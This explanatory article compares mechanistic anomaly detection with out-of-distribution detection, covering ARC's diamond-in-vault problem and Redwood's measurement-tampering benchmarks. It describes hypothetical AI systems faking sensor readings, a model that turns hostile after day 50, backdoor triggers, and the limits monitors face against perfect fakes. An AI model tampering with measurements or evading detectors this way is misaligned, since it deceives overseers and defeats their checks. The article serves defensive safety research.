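# Mechanistic anomaly detection compared with out-of-distribution and classical anomaly detection

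## What is a mechanistic anomaly, and how does it differ from an unusual input?

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of deciding whether a machine-learning model produced an output through the same internal processing it uses on data that people already trust. A mechanistic anomaly is a case where the processing that accounts for the model's outputs on trusted data does not account for the new output, though that output may look good. The idea comes from AI safety research, where one worry is that a system's results could pass every available check for the wrong reasons. The name and many of the tools come from anomaly detection, an older branch of statistics and machine learning that deals with data points that look unusual. A closely related task, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, deals with inputs from a different source than the reference data.

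### Scores, thresholds and activations

In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, explained ordinary anomaly detection using the example of a widget factory. The staff can't say exactly what a bad widget is, but they know that the average widget is good. So they measure every widget and hold back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements.

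The widgets that define the average are the trusted set, the examples whose behaviour is assumed to be normal. The detector gives each new widget a single number, its anomaly score, and flags the widget if the score reaches a threshold. In the factory, the score is the number of measurements out of range, and the threshold is two. Lowering the threshold catches more bad widgets but also throws away more good ones, so where to set it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

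Researchers who want to compare detectors without settling that question usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one, counting ties as half. Suppose two bad widgets score 5 and 3, and three good ones score 4, 2 and 1. The bad widget scores higher in five of the six possible bad-good pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

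The untrusted set contains the cases to be judged. They are unlabeled, and some may be normal and others anomalous. An online detector judges each case individually against the trusted set, while an offline detector can also use a whole batch of untrusted cases.

A neural network offers more to measure than a widget does. It passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another by taking weighted sums and applying a simple nonlinear function. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every input. Any method that works on widget measurements can also be applied to activations. For example, we can record the activations on the trusted set, calculate their average and spread, and flag a new input whose activations fall too far outside that range. Most of the difficulty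 lies in determining whether such a flag reveals anything about *why* the network gave its answer.

### Rare inputs and foreign inputs

"Unusual" can mean different things even before we consider mechanisms. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists five related problems (anomaly, novelty and outlier detection, open set recognition and OOD detection) that developed separately, with small differences in definition that often confuse readers. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) uses horses to distinguish three of them. An outlier is an improbable sample from the normal distribution, such as an extremely large horse. An anomaly, such as a zebra, comes from a different distribution. A novelty, such as a new breed of horse, comes from a new region of a normal distribution that is itself shifting. The same survey reserves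 "out-of-distribution" for inputs that belong to none of the training classes. Many tasks have no classes, so the broader sense, any sample from a distribution other than the reference one, is better suited to comparisons across tasks.

Rarity and foreignness (coming from a different distribution) need separate names because either can occur without the other. If the reference distribution is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a value more than 4 away from zero turns up about once in 16,000 draws. Such a value is an outlier, even though it comes from the reference distribution. A broken instrument that returns 0.1 every time produces readings from a different distribution, but each reading is close to the most probable value on the curve. A detector that scores rarity will flag the outlier but not the broken instrument's readings.

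*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of popular OOD detectors that rely on a trained network. Some of these detectors treat a large distance in the network's feature space, meaning the space of its activations, as equivalent to being out of distribution, and others treat high uncertainty the same way. The paper argues that this mismatch causes irreducible errors and that scaling up the model and the data does not remove it. Using activation distance to detect mechanistic anomalies adds a second mismatch, because the distance is an imperfect proxy for being out of distribution, which is itself only a proxy for unusual processing.

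### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, then at ARC, posed the mechanistic version of the problem in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model has but does not report.) In his example, a diamond sits in a vault in front of several cameras, and a model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. The diamond may appear in the predicted images because it stays in the vault, or because somebody tampered with the cameras or left a fake. The owner wants to tell these cases apart, even though the images can be identical.

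Christiano's proposal starts with a dataset of situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is. The next step is to look for an explanation, $\pi$, of how the model's weights produce such a specific pattern of predictions on that dataset, with consistent views from every angle and a shape that stays steady over time. If the model simulates physics, $\pi$ might be that the cameras pick up photons reflected off a stable arrangement of atoms, so each frame resembles the last. When the model again predicts a diamond on camera in a new case, the test is whether $\pi$ also explains that prediction.

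Normally, the cameras show the same picture of the diamond from frame to frame because its atoms stay in place under small disturbances. This explanation no longer holds if a robber swaps in a fake between two frames. The picture then stays the same because the robber built the fake to match. Even a replica that is exact down to the atom doesn't fit the normal explanation, because a theft is an enormous disturbance that happens to leave the arrangement as it was. If the robber tampers with the cameras instead, the picture no longer depends on photons from the diamond.

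All this assumes that the model's computation depends on whether a theft occurred. A predictor too crude to represent a robber would produce the same pictures through the same computation with or without a theft, so its internals would not reveal one. The example began as a thought experiment, but researchers now have a benchmark of tampered measurements on which to test detectors.

Abstractly, the problem involves a real-valued function $f$, a dataset $D$ on which $f(x)$ varies around its average $\mathbb{E}[f]$, and a new input $x^*$. One can think of $f$ as the model combined with some property of its output, such as whether the diamond will appear safe. The task is to determine how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the reasons that normally explain the variation on $D$, and how much needs a new reason. Classical anomaly detection tests whether $x^*$ is itself an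 outlier, a sign that some other process may have generated it. Christiano instead wanted to detect outliers in how $f$ *handles* $x^*$. He pointed out that a model may behave anomalously on an innocuous member of $D$ and normally on an outlier.

Jenner (2024), in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, put the problem in a form better suited to experiments. A task consists of a function $f$ (usually a neural network), a distribution of trusted inputs on which $f$ is assumed to behave normally, and a distribution of untrusted inputs that the detector must classify as normal or anomalous. The detector's builder has $f$, a sample of trusted inputs and perhaps some untrusted inputs without labels, since labels would make the task ordinary supervised learning. Whether an input is anomalous depends on $f$ as well as on the input, because two networks can process the same picture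 in different ways.

Jenner also reads the name as "[mechanistic anomaly] detection", meaning the detection of mechanistic anomalies by any method, rather than using mechanistic methods to detect any kind of anomaly. On this reading, an outlier test run on activations counts as mechanistic anomaly detection only if it picks out mechanistic anomalies, but the test can be simple.

An anomaly can be harmless, and Jenner expects a detector to flag some harmless cases. The hope is that, under the right notion of unusual reasons, it will also flag every bad case. Researchers disagree about how many harmless cases it would flag.

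### What counts as the same mechanism?

The 2022 proposal acknowledged the lack of an adequate notion of "explanation", and there is still no agreed formal definition of a mechanism, or of a reason for an output. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a mechanistic anomaly as an input on which a model gets a low loss (does well by the measure used in training) but for a "different reason" (quotation marks in the original) than the one behind its low average loss on the training distribution. Under this definition, the input is "perhaps" out of distribution, so it does not have to be unusual.

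Their illustration is a financial assistant that scores well on the training distribution because it makes good financial decisions, but scores well on a new input because it launders money and the scoring function does not detect this. Neyman (2024) developed the same example in a doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, and argued that inputs and outputs alone are not in general enough to expose such a case, because a good enough scoring function would already have used all the information in them.

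ARC tries to define a mechanistic anomaly using a hypothetical algorithm called a heuristic estimator. The estimator takes a mathematical expression, such as a model's loss on an input, and a list of arguments about that expression, then estimates its value from those arguments alone. One would give it the arguments that explain the model's success on the training distribution and use it to estimate the loss on a new input. If the estimated loss is high but the actual loss is low, something outside those arguments produced the success. This gap between the actual and estimated loss, called a residual, is the sign of a mechanistic anomaly.

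Nobody has built a satisfactory estimator of this kind. Neyman proved an obstacle in a simpler case, estimating the share of inputs accepted by a boolean circuit, which takes in bits and either accepts or rejects them. No efficient algorithm can produce estimates that average correctly over the settings of an input bit, respect any proof among the arguments, and lie between 0 and 1. This result assumes that the complexity classes P and PP are different, as theorists expect.

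More practical work uses a measurable proxy for a shared mechanism. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) treat two inputs as sharing a mechanism to the extent that the model's losses on them rise and fall together under small random changes to its weights. This proxy is workable, but it may not always match the intuitive idea of a shared mechanism.

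Much of the difficulty in defining a mechanistic anomaly is deciding how finely to describe the mechanism. Filan described to Xu an AI system that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and attacks from day 50 on. Its training covers only the first 40 days. The system runs the same check on day 50 as on every other day, so under a coarse description its mechanism has not changed. Xu replied that any explanation of the good behaviour in training must include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer holds and the detector should flag the case. This reply works because it describes the mechanism in more detail, but more detail also makes more ordinary inputs look anomalous.

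Christiano's post gives an extreme example of this drawback. In it, a billion equally important factors, each a slightly different kind of object permanence, together explain why diamonds look stable on camera. The detector treats any factor responsible for a billionth of the effect or less as suspect, because tampering might be that rare in the training data. It therefore cannot distinguish kind number 79,927,168 from tampering.

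*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses "mechanistic anomaly" in an unrelated sense. In its causal models of data, a mechanistic anomaly occurs when a variable's value is set from outside instead of by its normal causal mechanism, and the change spreads to whatever that variable influences. A measurement anomaly corrupts only the reading. A hacked camera in the vault is a measurement anomaly in this sense, but it can produce a mechanistic anomaly in ARC's sense, because ARC's term refers to the mechanism inside the predictor.

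### Four combinations

If inputs and mechanisms can each be usual or unusual, four kinds of case result.

| | Usual mechanism | Unusual mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual input** | An image classifier answers "airplane" for an ordinary photograph, from the airplane's features. | A circuit that compares numbers accepts an ordinary-looking triple through a coincidence. |
| **Unusual input** | A network adds two numbers larger than any in its training data, with the algorithm it learned there. | The classifier answers "airplane" because of a checkerboard patch in the picture. |

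The airplane examples come from Keenan and colleagues. The checkerboard is the trigger of a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the trigger is in the input. The model gives the same one-word answer for both pictures but computes it differently. The addition example comes from Xu, who would not want a detector to flag it, since the network is still doing what it learned to do. This is benign novelty, where an input is unlike the trusted set but nothing is wrong.

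A detector that looks only for unusual inputs flags the whole bottom row. It correctly flags the checkerboard, but it raises a false alarm over the large numbers and misses the coincidence. An ideal detector of mechanistic anomalies flags the right-hand column. The two detectors agree on ordinary photographs and conspicuous triggers, so an experiment can only tell them apart if it includes cases from the other diagonal, like the large numbers and the coincidence. A detector that responds only to a visible patch can still get a high AUROC on images that contain one.

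Xu divides the problem the same way. In the in-distribution case, new samples come from the trusted distribution and the model misbehaves once in, say, a billion cases. Here he accepts flagging every mechanism that has never appeared before. If the trusted set holds a million clean samples, false alarms should occur at a rate of around one in a million, because any mechanism much more common than that would already have appeared in the set. More data lowers the rate further. The out-of-distribution case has no such guarantee, because new situations bring new values of everything and the detector has to work out which of them matter.

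### A circuit with two reasons to accept

Neyman's thesis gives the example of a circuit that takes three positive integers $(a, b, c)$, computes $\max(a,b)$ and $\max(b,c)$, and accepts if the two are equal. It can accept for two reasons. If $b$ is at least as large as both $a$ and $c$, then both maxima equal $b$. If $a = c$, then both maxima are over the same pair of numbers, so they are equal for any $b$.

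Suppose the integers run from 1 to 1,000 and all one billion triples are equally likely. In 333,833,500 of them, $b$ is at least as large as $a$ and $c$, which is the usual reason the circuit accepts. This is the thesis's "probability $\frac{1}{3}$ or so". A million triples have $a = c$, and in 500,500 of those $b$ is also at least as large as the other two. The circuit accepts the remaining 499,500, such as (700, 699, 700), only because $a = c$. These make up about one in 670 of the triples it accepts.

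A classical detector with an exact density model of the inputs assigns every triple a probability of one in a billion. It therefore gives (700, 699, 700) the same score as (700, 701, 700), which the circuit accepts for the usual reason. All the scores tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. More data cannot help, because the model is already exact and the density carries no information about why the circuit accepts a triple.

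This depends on which inputs serve as the reference. If the trusted set held only triples that the circuit accepts for the usual reason, (700, 699, 700) would fall just outside the region they occupy, and a density model that traced the edge of that region exactly would flag it. But the rule "$b$ is at least as large as $a$ and $c$" defines that edge, so such a model would have had to learn the usual reason for acceptance. A smoother estimate would blur the edge and could miss (700, 699, 700), because it is one step from (700, 700, 700), which lies inside the region.

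Neyman uses the circuit to show what a good heuristic estimator would do. The estimator is given a single argument, a proof that the circuit accepts whenever $b$ is at least as large as $a$ and $c$. For (700, 701, 700) it should return 1, as the circuit does. The proof does not cover (700, 699, 700), so the estimate should be close to 0 although the circuit outputs 1. The large residual marks the case as anomalous.

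The evidence from the circuit's intermediate values, which stand in for activations, is more mixed than the evidence from its inputs. On (700, 699, 700) both maxima are 700, an ordinary pair of values that 490,000 triples produce for the usual reason and only 699 through the coincidence alone. A detector that records only the two maxima therefore has no evidence of the anomaly. A detector that also records $b$ does, because both maxima equal $b$ in every usual acceptance and here they exceed it by one. Since none of the three numbers is unusual on its own, a detector can use this evidence only if it measures the right activations and scores them in a way that registers a broken relation between them, even when the break is small.

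## When does a faked measurement look entirely normal?

In the circuit, a detector that recorded only the two maxima could not detect the coincidence, because the pair of values was ordinary. In measurement tampering, a person or an AI system deliberately creates the same situation by making the measurements indicate a good outcome that did not occur. The attempt succeeds only if the false readings match those of a real success.

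ARC suggested a toy version in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. One sensor is at position (25, 25) and another at (75, 75). In the training data, whenever the second sensor shows a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally, has passed over both. But two separate gliders with the right timing would produce the same readings.

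A detector that sees only the readings, $m$, gives them a score, $s(m)$. If a fake reproduces the readings of a real success exactly, both get the same score and the AUROC is 0.5. If the fakes are imperfect, the detector may do better than chance, but how much better is limited by $\delta$, the total variation distance between the readings of real and faked successes. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of readings. The AUROC cannot exceed $\frac{1}{2} + \delta - \frac{\delta^2}{2}$. For $\delta = 0.1$ the limit is 0.595, and no amount of data raises it. Control engineers face a similar limit with physical sensors, since an attacker can change the readings in some ways that no test of the readings will detect.

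A model that predicts the readings has more information, because its input includes the events that lead up to them. In the Game of Life, it receives the initial grid and the gliders that enter at the edges. The model has to track those gliders somehow to predict both sensors accurately, so its activations may differ between one glider and two even when its predictions are the same.

### One robbery, two outcomes

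*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduces four datasets, one of which recreates ARC's vault as short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it. A protector's code acts on the list, then a robber's code does. Three print statements measure the greatest shine of any item, the greatest hardness (a diamond has 5 for both), and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". A language model learns to predict the printed results from the program alone. The diamond counts as safe if it is still in the list at the end.

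Two of the paper's simplest examples show how the same readings can come about.

| | Diamond safe | Diamond stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Protector's code | Adds shiny glass at the end of the list | Adds a hard rock at the front, makes the shine check always return 5, and fixes the printed description |
| List before the robbery | Diamond, glass | Rock, diamond |
| Robber's code | Removes the last item | Removes the last item |
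| List after the robbery | Diamond | Rock |
| Shine reads 5 | Because of the diamond | Because the check always returns 5 |
| Hardness reads 5 | Because of the diamond | Because of the rock |
| Description contains "Diamond" | Because of the diamond | Because the text is fixed |

The robber runs the same line of code in both programs. One fact explains all three readings in the left-hand column, but each has a separate explanation in the right-hand column.

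Roger and colleagues sketch how a model might predict these readings. It could compute one value, $y$, for whether the diamond is there, and a value $t_i$ for whether something has tampered with measurement $i$, then predict a positive reading if either is true ($m_i = y \lor t_i$). The predictions are the same when the diamond is safe ($y = 1$) as when the thief has it and all the tampering works ($y = 0$ and every $t_i = 1$), so a detector has to recover $y$ or the $t_i$ from the activations.

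A trained model may not work this way. For example, a model that predicts whether a program will pass its tests might look for errors only in the lines that each test runs, and never compute whether the whole program is correct. Its activations would then contain no value of $y$ for a detector to find.

Redwood gives two arguments for optimism, both of which depend on having several measurements. The first is that botched tampering tends to make the measurements conflict, while an honest attempt that fails is more likely to make them all bad. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, for example, their footage disagrees. The second argument applies ARC's idea of a normal explanation to the agreement between good readings. When the diamond is safe, the step in the model that registers a diamond explains all the good readings. But a function that always returns 5 for shine gives no reason to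 expect a good hardness reading as well. This argument requires the model to share one computation of $y$ across all its predictions, and Redwood's researchers were unsure that it would.

In a follow-up post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, Redwood treats the task as a special case of fine-tuning strong models on labels from weaker models. Redwood argues that tampering detection is more likely to succeed than the general case.

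### The four datasets

Every dataset has a trusted set, in which the measurements always match the truth, and a wider, harder untrusted set, in which they may not. The trusted set includes both good and bad outcomes. An untrusted example whose measurements are all positive is a real positive if the good outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not. Someone building a detector gets the input texts, the measurements and which set each example belongs to, but not the truth labels. The researchers kept those labels for scoring and for training a classifier whose performance serves as a ceiling for the other methods.

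| Dataset | Question for the detector | Training examples | Trusted | Real positives | Fake positives | Fakes in validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | 25,000 in each of 8 variants | 20% | 32% | 8% | 40% |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in the story really reach its profit target? | 3,825 | 11% | 16% | 13% | 13% |
| Text properties | Does the text meet the last condition on a list? | 5,313 | 25% | 20% | 2% | 21% |
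| Function correctness | Is the program correct? | 113,560 | 10% | 36% | 4.5% | 40% |

The remaining training examples have at least one negative measurement. For the vault, the researchers wrote 29 easy action templates, which cannot produce tampering, and 76 hard ones, which can. Trusted programs use only easy templates, while untrusted programs mix the two kinds.

In the generated stories, an AI describes its plan for making a given profit by a deadline. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by visiting the bank's website, calling the bank and examining the transactions. GPT-4 also judges whether the money is there, and its judgment is treated as the truth. Trusted stories use very simple English. Untrusted stories include AIs that make real money by hacking or forgery, so that criminal language alone does not indicate tampering.

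The text properties task is more contrived. Each input contains a passage and a list of conditions that trigger edits to it. The last condition triggers edits that add expressions of joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. The measurements check whether the edited passage appears to contain positive emotions, predictions and a film reference. Other conditions can trigger similar edits and make all three checks positive.

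In the function correctness task, the measurements are test results. One fake positive is a program that should add two numbers but doubles the first. It passes because its only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Trusted programs have at most four lines. The input includes the tests, which makes the task artificial but lets the model predict the results.

Roger and colleagues compare their problem with several older ones. Their comparison with input anomaly detection comes down to six properties.

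| Property | Input anomaly detection | Tampering detection |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted data on which measurements match the truth | Yes | Yes |
| Wider untrusted data without truth labels | No | Yes |
| Several imperfect measurements on untrusted data | No | Yes |
| Measurements often causally downstream of the truth | No | Yes |
| Natural datasets | Yes | Partly |
| Focus on measurement tampering | No | Yes |

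The "no" for untrusted data describes the usual set-up, but offline anomaly detectors do use unlabelled batches. A larger difference is that tampering detectors must not flag harmless examples just for being unfamiliar. A real positive from the untrusted set also lies outside the trusted distribution, since it may contain actions or a writing style that the trusted set lacks. Methods that look for low-density regions are not designed to let such examples through, and many also assume that anomalies are extremely rare.

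### How the detectors work

The researchers first fine-tune a language model to predict every measurement, along with a combined value for whether all are positive. The model makes the combined prediction at the end of the text, and its activations there form a vector $h(x)$ for each input $x$. Most of the methods then freeze the model and train a probe, which is a linear classifier on $h(x)$. These methods differ mainly in the examples and labels they use to train the probe.

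The obvious way to detect fakes is to train the whole model, or only a probe, on trusted examples to predict whether all the measurements are positive. The labels are correct because the measurements match the truth on these examples. But "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive" fit the labels equally well, so the classifier may learn the second rule, which is useless for finding fakes. The researchers also tested a baseline that used the prediction model's own confidence that all measurements would be positive, in case it was lower for fakes.

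**Probing for evidence of tampering.** If some measurements on an untrusted example are positive and others negative, something has probably interfered with them. The probe learns to separate these inconsistent examples from the whole trusted set, and training leaves out all other untrusted data. The researchers then apply the probe to untrusted examples on which every measurement is positive. This works if complete tampering leaves traces in the activations like those of partial tampering. (A related proposal deletes parts of a plan to see whether the predicted sensors then disagree.)

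Dirtiness probing trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives. In the vault data, 8,000 real positives and 2,000 fakes share the label "untrusted", so the probe can rank the fakes as more suspicious only if they are less like the trusted examples than the real positives are. Of the paper's methods, this is the closest to OOD detection.

**Probing after concept erasure (PACE).** This method tries to prevent the probe from learning the useless rule. Let $U^+$ be the untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive and $U^-$ the other untrusted examples. The difference between their average activations gives a direction,

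$$d = \mathbb{E}_{U^+}[h(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{U^-}[h(x)], \qquad n = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

The method removes the part of each activation vector that lies along this direction, replacing $h$ with $h - \langle h, n \rangle n$, and then trains a probe on the trusted set as before. Because this removes the linear information about the combined measurement, the probe may have to use something else that predicts the outcome, perhaps whether the diamond is actually there.

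**Exclusion fine-tuning** changes the model as well as the final classifier. It continues training on the individual measurements with all the data, but leaves the untrusted positives out of training on the combined prediction. (One sentence in the paper describes the excluded examples as negatives, but the formula and the appendix exclude the positives.) The model therefore never receives an example in which signs of tampering lead to a positive combined label. If it computes $y$ and the $t_i$ separately, its combined prediction may come to depend on $y$ alone.

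The scores that follow are AUROCs for telling real positives from fakes.

### Where they worked and where they failed

On the vault data, all four specialised methods beat the baselines. With CodeGen 350M, a small language model trained on code, probing for evidence of tampering reached 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The paper is inconsistent about how close these results come to the ceiling set by training on the ground truth. According to the main text, no method comes close, but a summary table lists four that do. Redwood's own online summary, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, gives the more pessimistic assessment for the datasets as a whole.

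Dirtiness probing scores 0.91 on the vault, which makes the vault a weaker test of mechanistic anomaly detection than it first appears. A fake positive must contain at least one hard action, because the easy templates cannot produce tampering, but a real positive need not depend on any. A method that scores unfamiliarity can therefore do well without identifying the mechanism. In its favour, dirtiness probing measures unfamiliarity in the activations behind the combined prediction, which may filter out novelty unrelated to the measurements.

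Success on the vault is also weak evidence that the model represents the diamond as stolen. When the researchers replaced Python keywords, symbols and common words with random letters, the model predicted the measurements almost as well and the detectors' scores stayed similar. They took this as a hint that the model relied mostly on patterns in the data rather than on its knowledge of Python. Exclusion fine-tuning also did not seem to work for the intended reason. With the same exclusions, training only the combined prediction and not the individual measurements gave 0.90, about the same as the full method.

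More encouragingly, the detectors performed about as well on programs built from action templates that the researchers had held out of training. The tampering and dirtiness probes also stayed accurate as the ratio of fakes to real positives changed, though PACE did better than both when fakes were relatively common. To set a threshold without truth labels, the researchers modelled the scores of all the untrusted positives as a mixture of two bell curves, one for fakes and one for real positives. They aimed to miss 5% of the fakes, and the tampering probe missed 3.8% and the dirtiness probe 3.5%. This method needs a large untrusted batch with two clear groups of scores.

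The generated stories were harder. The tampering probe did best, dirtiness probing and PACE also beat the baselines, and exclusion fine-tuning performed poorly. Probes trained on the trusted set scored significantly below 0.5, so they usually rated fake successes above real ones. Some feature that the probes learned to associate with success on trusted stories must correlate with fake success on untrusted ones. The paper does not identify this feature, but thoroughness is a plausible candidate. If plans in the trusted stories fail mainly because they are poor, a probe that gives high scores to detailed, competent plans will also give one to an elaborate forgery. Reversing the scores would make the detectors useful, but a builder without truth labels would not know to do it.

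The tampering probe failed on a variant of the stories in which the researchers added a passage to each input stating whether the auditor would find inconsistent results or evidence of tampering. The probe apparently learned to detect whether the auditor would notice tampering instead of whether tampering had occurred, so it would miss a perfect fake, where tampering occurs but the auditor doesn't notice. Training an entire model from scratch on the same labels worked much better, with some versions reaching 0.9 to 0.95. On an easier variant without the deliberately confusing stories, the tampering and dirtiness probes both solved the task as far as the researchers could measure.

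On text properties, the tampering and dirtiness probes beat chance and the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling. On function correctness, the simple baselines did better than exclusion fine-tuning and the probes. This is partly because the underlying models could not predict the measurements well. Their AUROC for individual measurements was 0.97 on the vault and 0.92 on the stories, but 0.84 on text properties and 0.77 on function correctness. Both harder datasets also lack cases in which failed tampering leaves strong evidence. In function correctness, mixed test results often mean only that an honest program has a bug, so the tampering probe trains on misleading labels.

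### Detection without botched attempts

The researchers scripted all the tampering in these datasets, and no AI system was trying to evade the detectors. They expected this to matter in practice, because training an AI to avoid signs of tampering could leave plenty of complete fakes but very few botched ones, which the best method needs as training data. They suggested getting that data by having people write examples of partial tampering, or by rewarding a copy of the system for tampering in a safer environment.

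Few people used the benchmark at first. In a review below Redwood's summary, a reader counted only two citations and regretted the lack of follow-up. The whole approach depends on robust, redundant measurements, and the reader also doubted that anyone could build these for most of the important tasks people want advanced AI to do.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, tested a method that needs no botched tampering attempts. ACE directly addresses the flaw in trusted-set training by trying to learn both rules when two fit the trusted data equally well. It trains two classifiers to give the correct answer on trusted examples and to disagree on a small share of the untrusted ones. At each step it finds the examples where the classifiers are already closest to the desired disagreement, then trains them to disagree there more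 confidently. For tampering, the researchers allowed only one kind of disagreement, in which the classifier for measurements answers yes and the classifier for the real outcome, which serves as the detector, answers no. Because ACE treats the untrusted set as unlabelled, it does not matter whether any measurements there conflict.

Daniels and colleagues ran ACE on the vault and the generated stories, averaging over eight random seeds. Probing for evidence of tampering still had the highest AUROCs, 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the vault and did much better than the baselines on the stories. The tampering probe's scores were higher than the 0.95 and 0.86 that they attribute to the original paper. They suspect that small differences in the underlying prediction models explain the gap, and they warn against comparing the two sets directly.

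ACE needs an assumption about how common tampering is. The researchers required the classifiers to disagree on at least 10% of the untrusted examples, and about 10% of the untrusted examples were fake positives. In their image and text experiments outside the tampering benchmark, performance fell when the assumed minimum was higher than the true rate of disagreement. A builder who suspects tampering but has never caught any would have to guess the minimum or infer it from how the training loss behaves on held-out data.

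## What do covariate, semantic and concept shift change inside a model?

Unlike the trusted examples, the untrusted examples in the tampering datasets contain unfamiliar actions and writing styles, and in some of them good readings no longer mean a good outcome. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, and researchers distinguish three kinds. Let $x$ be an input and $y$ its correct label. $P(x)$ is the distribution of inputs, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the distribution of correct labels for a given input.

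Covariate shift changes $P(x)$ but not the set of classes or $P(y \mid x)$. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of dogs might receive sketches of dogs, for which "dog" is still the right answer.

Semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from training, so $P_{\text{train}}(y) = 0$ for each. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane.

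Concept shift changes $P(y \mid x)$. Suppose a model decides from customers' ages whether a shop may sell them alcohol, and the legal age rises from 18 to 21. The same people come into the shop, but the right answer for a 19-year-old is now "no". The shift is pure if $P(x)$ stays the same.

According to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), people who monitor data streams usually call a change in $P(x)$ virtual drift and a change in $P(y \mid x)$ real drift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as two independent axes, since a picture can show a familiar object at night or a new object in daylight. In practice a new class almost always changes $P(x)$ too, so semantic shift differs from covariate shift in that the model has no correct label to give.

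If a network's weights are fixed and it uses no randomness, its activations and output depend only on its input. A shift can therefore change them only by changing the input.

| | Covariate shift | Semantic shift | Pure concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs, $P(x)$** | Change | Change | Stay the same |
| **Classes** | Same | New | Same |
| **Correct labels, $P(y \mid x)$** | Same | Outside the model's set of labels | Change |
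| **Activations** | Usually change, by a little or a lot | May match those of a known class | Stay the same |
| **Mechanism** | Same if the learned features survive | May be the one for a known class | Stays the same |
| **Output** | Right if the learned features still work | Always wrong | Wrong wherever the correct label has changed |

A model's mechanism can change while its output stays correct. In the backdoor example from the first section, the checkerboard patch is a covariate shift, and "airplane" is still the right answer, but the model reaches it through a different mechanism.

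### When only the appearance changes

The size of a change in activations is a poor guide to whether the mechanism has changed. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) applied a zoom to a photograph that an image classifier had labelled "ostrich" with almost 100% confidence. The classifier still labelled it "ostrich", with 98% confidence. Three OOD detectors had rated the original photograph as more normal than 99% of pictures from new classes, but they rated the zoomed version as more normal than only 84%, 62% and 61% of them. The stable label suggests, but doesn't prove, that the classifier was still using the same features.

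Activations also do not change in proportion to the visible change in the input. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few black pixels may barely affect a network's later activations, while an almost invisible adversarial change can alter them drastically.

To find out which kind of shift detectors respond to, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built a dataset of new classes that look as much as possible like the known ones. The known classes are the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs. The 637 new classes, with 31,807 pictures, come from the larger collection that ImageNet-1K was drawn from. The researchers removed every class that contained a known class or belonged to one, then chose from the rest by hand and filtered out mislabelled pictures. For covariate shift, they used examples such as sketches of the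 known classes.

The table gives AUROCs for detecting the new classes, averaged over 13 networks. Softmax confidence is the probability the classifier assigns to its top answer. The other detectors use activations, which ViM combines with the classifier's outputs.

| Detector | New classes against ordinary photographs | New classes against sketches of known classes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.80 | 0.46 |
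| ViM | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.59 | 0.26 |

All the scores in the right-hand column are below 0.5, so the detectors usually rated a sketch of a known object as stranger than a photograph of an unknown one. Methods based on activation distance had this problem most. On OpenImage-O, a set of new classes from a different source, the best of the newer detectors beat softmax confidence by 0.055. On ImageNet-OOD, the margin was less than 0.01. When the task was to catch wrong answers of any kind, softmax confidence did best in every comparison.

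The same researchers ran detectors on five networks with random weights. An untrained network has no learned mechanism and has seen no data, so no input should count as in or out of distribution for it. Yet the detectors rated blurred pictures as abnormal and noisy ones as normal, and scored at about chance on ImageNet-OOD. Activation-based detectors therefore partly measure properties of the image that affect activations whatever the network has learned. Anyone using such a detector to find mechanistic anomalies can easily run it on an untrained copy of the network as a control.

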